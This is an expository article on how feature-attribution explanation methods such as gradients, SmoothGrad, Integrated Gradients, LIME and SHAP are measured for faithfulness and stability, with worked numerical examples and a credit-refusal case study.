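# Faithfulness, stability and Pareto optimality of explanation methods: can one method be best at everything?

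## Explanation methods and what is asked of them

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model, usually with one of its outputs, and returns an account of what that output depended on. Researchers developed these methods because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated for even an expert to read directly. A lender might use one to state why it refused a loan, and an engineer might use one to check whether an image classifier relies on the animal in a photograph or on the grass behind it.

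Users want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. They also want it to be stable, meaning that it stays much the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed used in training or an imperceptible detail of the input. If one method is more faithful and another is more stable, does a user have to choose between them, or could a third method beat both?

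For example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, and an explanation method gives low income as the main reason. The bank then trains the same kind of model again on the same data with a different random seed. The new model also turns the applicant down, but now the main reason is the ratio of debt to income. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated a similar situation with 10,000 loan applications, five correlated income features (salary, bonus, overtime and so on) and 25 trained models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused in the simulation, the main reason depended on which model was explained. This figure comes from synthetic data with several nearly interchangeable features, so it does not estimate how often real lenders face the problem. In 32,581 real loans from the American company Lending Club, they found no unstable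 pairs of features, because the correlated features there differed clearly in importance.

Both explanations in the loan case can be accurate descriptions of their own models, since the two models may weigh income and debt differently. In that case, a more accurate explanation method would leave the applicant just as puzzled. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) cites user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but did better at "what if" reasoning with explanations that varied little between similar inputs.

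### Models, gradients and feature attribution

Here, a trained model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a single number $f(x)$. The entries $x_i$ are the features, such as an applicant's income and age, or the brightness of each pixel in an image. If the model has several classes, $f(x)$ is its score for the class being explained. Training determines $f$, and retraining with a different random seed or data sample may produce a somewhat different $f$.

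The gradient of $f$ at $x$, $\nabla f(x)$, gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature alone changes slightly. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ at the point $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ at $(3, 1)$, so the gradient generally depends on the point. Neural networks have usable gradients almost everywhere. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero between them, so methods that rely on gradients are of no use for decision trees.

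A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a score $\phi_i$ for its contribution to the model's output. There are other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision. Most research on whether faithfulness and stability conflict concerns feature attribution, and five methods appear in it repeatedly.

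### How five common methods compute their scores

The oldest of the five simply uses the gradient as the explanation:

$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x)$$

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability at a single data point as an "explanation vector" for classifiers in general. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image networks and produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which the score of a given class is most sensitive. The method takes little compute, but a well-known weakness is that the gradient can be zero for a feature that has affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-feature model, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient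 is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked, because a small change at $x = 2$ does not affect the output.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* because saliency maps for images tend to look speckled. They gradually changed an image into another that humans couldn't tell apart from it, and the gradient at one pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. Judging the maps by eye, they found that on an image network, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best and using more than 50 samples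 changed little. They conceded that the speckle might faithfully reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing removes accurate information.

SmoothGrad in effect explains a different model from $f$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the average above, taken over unlimited samples, is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, whose output at $x$ is the mean of $f$ over the noisy copies of $x$. This result holds for the signed average that Smilkov and colleagues defined, but not for a common variant that takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging.

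Integrated Gradients deals with the flat-region problem by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then collects the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

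In the one-feature example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations to compute it. The method's drawback is that choosing a different baseline to represent "absence" gives different scores for the same prediction.

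LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no gradient, only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. A list $z$ of ones and zeros describes an altered copy of the input, with 1 for each part kept and 0 for each part removed. LIME generates many such copies at random, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear model to the results:

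$$\phi(x) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \bigl( f(h_x(z)) - w \cdot z \bigr)^2$$

Here $h_x(z)$ is the altered copy, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, so the fit is best near the original. A cap on the number of non-zero scores keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to religion, which showed that much of the accuracy came from quirks of the dataset.

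SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes over a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the features are the players. One starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess when nothing about the input is known, and reveals the features one at a time. Each revelation shifts the expected output. Because the size of the shift can depend on what came before, SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

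$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected output once the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random order. For a linear model with independent features, the formula becomes $w_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If a credit score rises by 2 points per thousand dollars of income, an applicant who earns ten thousand dollars above the average gets a SHAP score of +20 for income.

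Computing the scores exactly requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets of features. Sarpong and Commey put the general limit at about 20 features, although a faster exact algorithm exists for decision trees. When exact computation is impractical, software estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. Many implementations also simplify $v(S)$ by filling in the unknown features with values drawn independently of the known ones. This simplified definition agrees with the original when the features are independent. Features in lending are normally correlated, so two analysts using different definitions can report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction.

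### The completeness axiom

One formal requirement runs through this literature. The completeness axiom asks that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the completeness axiom is appealing because it gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning. For example, someone who wants to know how a model set an insurance premium can read each score as an amount of money. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because integrating the gradient along the line from $x'$ to $x$ and summing over all features gives the total change in $f$. SHAP satisfies it with the average output in place of $f(x')$, because the changes in output add up to the difference between the actual and average outputs,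 whatever order the features are added in. Lundberg and Lee call the property "local accuracy". They prove that, for a given definition of removing a feature, the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution that has this property and two others: absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows regardless of which other features are present. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not satisfy the completeness axiom in general.

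The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ shows how the methods differ. It equals 1 there and 0 at both baselines below. The rows for Integrated Gradients and SHAP follow a worked example by Sarpong and Commey, and the others come directly from the formulas above.

| Method and setting | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad, unlimited samples | 1 | 1 | 2 |
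| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, removed features set to 0, equal weights | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| SHAP, removed features set to 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

No row contains a mistake. A gradient is a rate of change, so its entries need not sum to 1. LIME's scores sum to less than 1 because a straight-line fit cannot reproduce a product exactly.

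Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, however. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire change of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller feature all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley formula gives each feature ½, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Both methods satisfy the axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. Caraker and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense, unrelated to sums, for rankings that order every pair of features without ties. "Total ranking" is a clearer name for these.

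### Single predictions, whole models and methods

All five formulas give local explanations, which concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs. The reason on a refusal letter is local, while a bank's statement that income is the most important factor in its lending model is global. A common way to produce a global explanation is to average local ones. For example, Caraker and colleagues rank features by their mean absolute SHAP value over a set of test inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer to show users a small selection of representative local explanations. Local and global explanations can differ, because a feature that matters for most applicants may play no part in a particular refusal. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) use the terms differently in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They call a plain gradient "local" and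 a gradient multiplied by the input "global", though both concern a single prediction.

An explanation is a single list of $d$ scores, while a method is a rule that produces such a list for any suitable model and any input. The method's settings are part of the rule, so SmoothGrad with 10% noise and SmoothGrad with 20% noise can score differently on both faithfulness and stability. A single list can be faithful to $f$ at $x$, but stability only makes sense for several lists, from neighbouring inputs or from retrained models. Tadesse and colleagues point out that making a method's explanation robust at one input means also settling its explanations at nearby inputs, which have neighbours of their own. Stability alone is trivial to achieve, since, as Yeh and colleagues note, a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

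## Faithfulness and why its measures disagree

A faithful explanation reflects what the model computes, but this definition doesn't specify which part of the model's behaviour matters. A gradient accurately describes how the output responds to slight changes in the input, but it may poorly predict what would happen if a feature were missing altogether. Researchers have proposed many formulas for measuring faithfulness, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

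Inconsistent vocabulary makes matters worse. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas in the literature and found that papers often use one word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. For example, one paper uses "completeness" to mean how much of a model's accuracy remains when only a set of high-level concepts is available for the prediction, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

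### How the common measures work

Function matching treats the explanation as a small model in its own right and compares its predictions with those of the real model:

$$\text{FM}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Bigl[\bigl(f(u) - g_\phi(u)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $u$ is a random input near $x$, and $g_\phi$ is a simple, usually linear model built from the scores. One can replace the squared error with another loss, such as the share of inputs on which the two models predict different classes. LIME computes its scores by minimising a weighted loss of this kind.

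Gradient matching compares the scores directly with the model's gradient:

$$\text{GM}(\phi) = \lVert \phi(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

The plain gradient has a loss of zero by definition. Not everyone would count such a formula as a measure of faithfulness. The survey by Subhash and colleagues lists a very similar formula as a measure of complexity. That version applies to networks whose output is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input.

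Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, compares changes in the output:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I \cdot \phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The perturbation $I$ is a random vector subtracted from the input. The product $I \cdot \phi(x)$ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change. The user decides how to draw $I$, which might be a small amount of noise or might set some features to a baseline value.

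Infidelity is identical to function matching if $g_\phi$ is a linear model that agrees exactly with $f$ at $x$. Subhash and colleagues describe LIME as optimal for infidelity, but this is true only if LIME's linear model meets that condition, which the usual formula does not require. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, LIME gave each feature ⅓, half the score of ⅔ that minimizes infidelity over the same four on/off copies.

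Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for language models. Both evaluate a list $R$ of important features. For a feature attribution, $R$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring features.

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

The input $x_R$ keeps only the features in $R$, and $x_{\setminus R}$ keeps the rest. Here $f$ gives the probability of the class that the model predicted for $x$. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the listed features nearly reproduce the output by themselves. Comprehensiveness should be high, since the output then falls sharply when those features are removed. Reversing its sign turns comprehensiveness into a criterion where lower is better.

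These two measures can conflict even for very simple models. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present. Both are present, but the explanation lists only the first. That feature alone reproduces the output, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible score. Removing it leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible score. If the model instead outputs 1 only if both features are present, the same explanation scores 1 on both measures, which is the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness.

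Small differences in definition matter too. Subhash and colleagues write both measures with absolute values, so an explanation scores worse if its features alone push the probability above $f(x)$, whereas in the original version it scores better. Researchers also choose the length of the list, and *ERASER* offers a version that averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, removes many random groups of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. Doubling every score changes an explanation's infidelity but not its faithfulness correlation.

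### Several methods are each the most faithful

For infidelity, Yeh and colleagues worked out which explanation is best. Finding it is an ordinary regression problem, in which the perturbations are the data, the observed changes in output are the values to predict, and the scores are the coefficients. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$\phi^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[I I^\top\bigr]^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[I \, (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr]$$

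The formula works if the matrix $\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]$ is invertible, so the perturbations must vary in every direction. Yeh and colleagues express each change in output through the integrated gradient between $x - I$ and $x$. The best explanation is then a weighted average of Integrated Gradients over many baselines, much as SmoothGrad is an average of gradients.

The result depends on how the user draws $I$, and particular choices lead to familiar methods:

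- If each perturbation changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best explanation is the gradient.
- If each perturbation sets one feature to zero, the best explanation is occlusion, which scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is missing.
- If each perturbation sets a random group of features to zero, and a group of $k$ features has a probability proportional to $1 / \bigl[\binom{d}{k} k (d - k)\bigr]$, the best explanation is the Shapley value.
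- If the only perturbation goes from the input to a fixed baseline, every explanation that satisfies the completeness axiom is equally good.

In every case except the gradient, one multiplies each score in $\phi^*$ by the feature's distance from its baseline to turn a rate of change into a contribution.

The earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, shows how much the choice of perturbation matters. Near this input only $x_1$ affects the output, so the gradient multiplied by the input gives contributions of 1 and 0. Occlusion gives 1 and 1, because the output falls from 1 to 0 when either feature is set to 0. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, as before. The table below shows the infidelity of each explanation under three kinds of perturbation. In the first two, each feature is equally likely to change. For tiny changes, the figures are in units of the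 squared step size.

| Explanation | Contributions | Infidelity, tiny change to one feature | Infidelity, one feature missing | Infidelity, both features missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 1/18 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | 5/36 | ¼ | 0 |

The gradient is best for tiny changes, and occlusion is best when one feature is missing. The Shapley value is best under its own perturbations, which combine the last two columns. The formula for these perturbations puts infinite weight on removing all features at once, so only explanations whose contributions add up to exactly 1 can be best. Of those, the Shapley value has the lowest infidelity when one feature is missing.

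The gradient, occlusion and the Shapley value are therefore each the most faithful explanation of this prediction under a different version of the same measure. Saying that one method is more faithful than another means little without specifying the measure and how it alters the input.

Yeh and colleagues, for example, designed a new explanation to minimise infidelity when random squares of an image are missing. On images of handwritten digits, its infidelity for missing squares was 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP, 1.88 for Integrated Gradients times the input and 2.38 for the gradient times the input. When they switched to SHAP's own perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. Apart from sampling error, each method is mathematically guaranteed to have the lowest infidelity on its own perturbations, so neither result is independent evidence that one method is better.

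They also tested whether infidelity is related to what people learn from an explanation. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied only on the image and another only on the caption, and 16 people tried to tell from an explanation which half the model had used. Participants were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity for removing the left or right half, compared with 53% for Integrated Gradients, 50% for SmoothGrad and 47% for the gradient, all close to chance. Each figure is based on only 32 answers. The perturbation also removed exactly the halves that participants had to choose between, so the study is better evidence for fitting the perturbation to the question than for infidelity in general.

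### One prediction with three different winners

Measures of different types can disagree just as sharply. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four features that are each either on or off. They explain its output for the input with all four on, and they remove a feature by switching it off. These are the outputs that matter for the example:

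| Features that are on | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |

Dividing the outputs by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any ranking. The model is fairly ordinary, since switching a feature on never lowers its output.

Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions, here called A, B and C. They compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and they compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the two highest-scoring features.

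| Attribution | Scores of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of A's scores equals the drop in output when that feature is missing: 20 − 8 = 12 for feature 1, 20 − 17 = 3 for feature 2, and so on. A's infidelity is therefore 0. But its top two features by themselves produce an output of only 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Without those two features the output is 6, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14, also the worst.

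Of the attributions A, B and C, A does best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness, so any two of these measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The measures disagree because the features interact. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other three are on and hardly any when only feature 2 is on, and no list of four numbers can express both facts.

Even infidelity alone can give different rankings in this example, depending on which features we remove. If we remove the four pairs of features in the table of outputs instead of single features, A still ranks first, but C now ranks ahead of B, with an infidelity of 107.25 against 113.25.

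The example is artificial and proves only that such reversals can happen, although studies of real models have also found faithfulness measures in conflict.

### What could justify choosing one measure

Some researchers have drawn pessimistic conclusions from these conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues cite one study that judged some fidelity measures too unreliable for real use, and another that doubted whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for networks that process graphs. Shanklin and colleagues think the measures conflict because the same explanation can be read as different claims, and each measure tests one of them. A list of features can mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. A set of scores can be a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of features, or just a way to pick the top few.

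To make the choices visible, they write a measure of faithfulness as

$$\text{Faith}(\phi) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with $x$. The rule $\ell$ grades the model's response to each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades, usually by averaging. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form and show that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Because the match is exact, they argue, the measures define different quantities rather than imprecisely estimating the same one. If so, better estimation would not end the disagreement, and a user has to decide which claim to make with the explanation.

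The argument is limited because the framework admits only measures that test a fixed model through its outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject that standard. The eight measures share this standard partly because the framework excludes measures that don't. Shanklin and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion to measures of this type, for feature attributions and lists of features.

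They test their approach on credit refusals in the United States. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but does not prescribe a method for selecting them. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo (Nair, Feng and colleagues) proposed one, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses a form of the Shapley value to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors. The refusal notice names the factors with the largest shares.

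Shanklin and colleagues give good reasons for one part of such a measure, the choice of reference. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and to help applicants see where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference close to the approval threshold. So does one of the examples in the official interpretation, which compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

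The rules don't specify how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice limited to the top two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contains a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

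Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not solve the problem. A model might apply a penalty when at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute the penalty to neither factor.

The case therefore supports a particular kind of reference but does not settle how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues do not examine how the measure should grade and combine the comparisons. These questions remain open even with a statute, an official interpretation and a published procedure, and most uses of explanations offer less guidance.

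### Inputs unlike the training data

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and many versions of infidelity depend on removing features. A model normally cannot run with missing inputs, so each removed value has to be replaced with something, such as a zero, an average, a grey patch or a value from another applicant. The resulting input may resemble nothing in the training data. For example, a 20-year-old applicant given the 25-year credit history of a reference applicant is a person who cannot exist. The model never learned how to treat such a case, so its output may drop sharply because the input is strange rather than because the missing feature was important. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) discuss this as the out-of-distribution problem.

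The problem also makes deception possible. Subhash and colleagues describe attacks that hide important features from LIME and SHAP explanations by exploiting the methods' dependence on altered inputs. An auditor looking for discrimination could then miss it.

One response is to use more natural replacements for the removed pixels. Some measures start from a blurred copy of the image instead of a blank one, and some explanation methods use a generative model to fill in the missing part. Yeh and colleagues removed whole squares because removing scattered pixels takes away little information when their neighbours remain. Natural replacements in general face a similar difficulty, since a more plausible filling is more likely to restore the information the test was supposed to remove. The choice of filling also significantly affects the score, as Subhash and colleagues stress, so each new filling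 amounts to a new measure.

Another test, ROAR (Hooker and colleagues, 2019), removes the highest-scoring features from the data, trains a new model on what remains and checks how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on data with gaps, such inputs are no longer outside its training distribution. But the new model is not the one being explained. If two features carry the same information and one is removed, the new model can use the other, even if the original model relied entirely on the removed one. The test is therefore better at measuring how much information the features contain than at measuring faithfulness to a particular model. Developers can avoid this problem by training the original model on inputs with gaps, but outside auditors do not control training.

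One can also reject part of the objection. A model's response to a strange input is still part of its behavior, and an engineer who wants to know how a system behaves when a sensor breaks needs to know about it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of a measure's definition or a source of error in it, and suggest that the answer depends on the setting. If a credit notice is meant to help people improve or correct their applications, that is a reason to compare those applications only with ones that someone could actually submit.

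## Stability and its different meanings

Anyone who wants to measure stability first has to decide what to vary. Papers use the word "stability" for at least four different tests.

| Test | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | The input, slightly | The scores |
| Retraining stability | The random seed or data sample used in training | The scores or their order |
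| Stability to settings and sampling | The method's settings or its random draws | The scores or their order |
| Stability to added features | The set of features shown to the model | The model's prediction |

An explanation can pass three of these tests perfectly and fail the other. Suppose a lender's data contain income twice, in two columns that always agree. One training run produces the linear model $2x_1 + x_2$ and another produces $x_1 + 2x_2$, which gives every applicant the same score. The gradient of the first model is $(2, 1)$ everywhere, so changing the input cannot alter it, and computing it involves no settings or random draws. If the lender approves anyone who scores at least 1.5, an applicant with $x = (1, 1)$ gets the loan whether the model uses only the top feature, for a score of 2, or both features, for a score of 3. But retraining can change the gradient to $(1, 2)$,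 which reverses the ranking of the two features.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring input robustness by the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

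The user chooses the radius $r$. Yeh and colleagues leave out the denominator and call the result max-sensitivity. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean over random neighbours:

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert, \qquad S_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert$$

For all three, lower means more stable. Max-sensitivity is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz constant, but a small max-sensitivity does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. This difference matters for neural networks because many consist of units that compute $\max(0, x)$, whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises above 0. The table below shows the three measures for the gradient of one such unit, with a radius of 0.1 and neighbours drawn evenly from that range.

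| Input | Lipschitz constant | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.09 | 11.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the input approaches 0 from above, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit, while max-sensitivity stays at 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it is finite whenever the scores are bounded. When the input is 0.09, only one neighbour in twenty has a different explanation, so the average is low, but the worst case is as bad as before. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends looking at the worst case where the stakes are high. Subhash and colleagues point out, however, that a few isolated points can determine the maximum for an explanation that is otherwise smooth.

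To describe a method over a whole dataset, one can average over pairs of inputs instead:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} \, \lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(x_j) \rVert^2$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is large for similar inputs and small or zero for distant ones. This average pairwise difference needs no artificial inputs, but it is not very informative if the dataset contains few close neighbours.

Maxima are hard to compute. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, adds random noise to the input several times and reports the largest change in the explanation. The true maximum is at least that large. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide where to look next. They allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The shorter search should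 have made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola still concluded that methods of this type, which repeatedly query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than gradient-based ones.

LIME's random sampling produces different scores even for the same input. When two inputs are very close, dividing this noise by the distance between them gives a huge ratio. A Lipschitz estimate for LIME therefore mixes robustness to input changes with sampling noise, unless the random draws are fixed.

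Measured stability also depends on the distance used to compare explanations. If all the scores double from one input to the next, the ordinary distance is large, but the cosine distance, which *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) lists as an option, is zero because the proportions have not changed. The three measures above also depend on the units of the scores. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten makes the method look ten times less stable, so it is doubtful whether the stability of gradients and SHAP values can be compared this way.

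### Stability relative to the model

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that these measures assume the model treats similar inputs alike. In their illustration, a small network assigns an input and its slightly altered copies to the same class, but for some copies the activity inside the network looks more like that of the other class. If the network reaches the same answer in a different way, a faithful explanation could well differ too.

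Their relative stability divides the percentage change in the explanation by a measure of how much something else has changed:

$$\text{RS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\bigl\lVert (\phi(x) - \phi(x')) / \phi(x) \bigr\rVert}{\max\bigl(D(x, x'), \epsilon\bigr)}$$

The division inside the norm is feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. There are three versions of $D$:

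- For relative input stability, $D$ is the percentage change in the input.
- For relative representation stability, $D$ is the percentage change in the activity of a layer inside the network.
- For relative output stability, $D$ is the change in the model's raw output score, before its conversion to a class or probability.

The second version requires access to the inside of the model, while the third needs only its outputs.

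Agarwal and colleagues compared the gradient, the gradient times the input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigned scores at random. They used three datasets on credit risk, bail and income, with 100 test cases from each and 50 altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output versions of stability, and on average it outperformed the other methods by 12.7%.

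This result is weaker evidence for SmoothGrad than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues set SmoothGrad's noise parameter to 0.05, the same value they used to alter the numerical inputs, and a different setting would have given a different figure. They also did not measure faithfulness in this comparison, and a constant explanation would have scored perfectly on all three versions.

Using percentages solves the problem of units, but a score that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 then counts as much as one that moves from 1 to 2, so irrelevant features can dominate the result. Relative stability also measures only the size of a change. If the model starts relying on income instead of age, an explanation that switches from age to postcode can do just as well as one that switches to income.

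### Retraining the model

Retraining stability keeps the input and the explanation method fixed and compares explanations from several trained models. Researchers usually compare the order of the features, since a refusal letter or a report often lists only the most important ones. Kendall's rank correlation between two rankings of $d$ features is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 \times \text{number of pairs in opposite order}}{d(d-1)/2}$$

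It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's rank correlation has the same range but uses the differences between each feature's positions in the two rankings.

One can also look at a single pair of features. If a share $p$ of retrained models rank feature $i$ above feature $j$, two models drawn at random disagree about the pair with probability

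$$2p(1 - p)$$

This swap rate is 0 if all models agree and at most ½, when both orders are equally likely. The expected Kendall correlation is 1 minus twice the average swap rate over all pairs.

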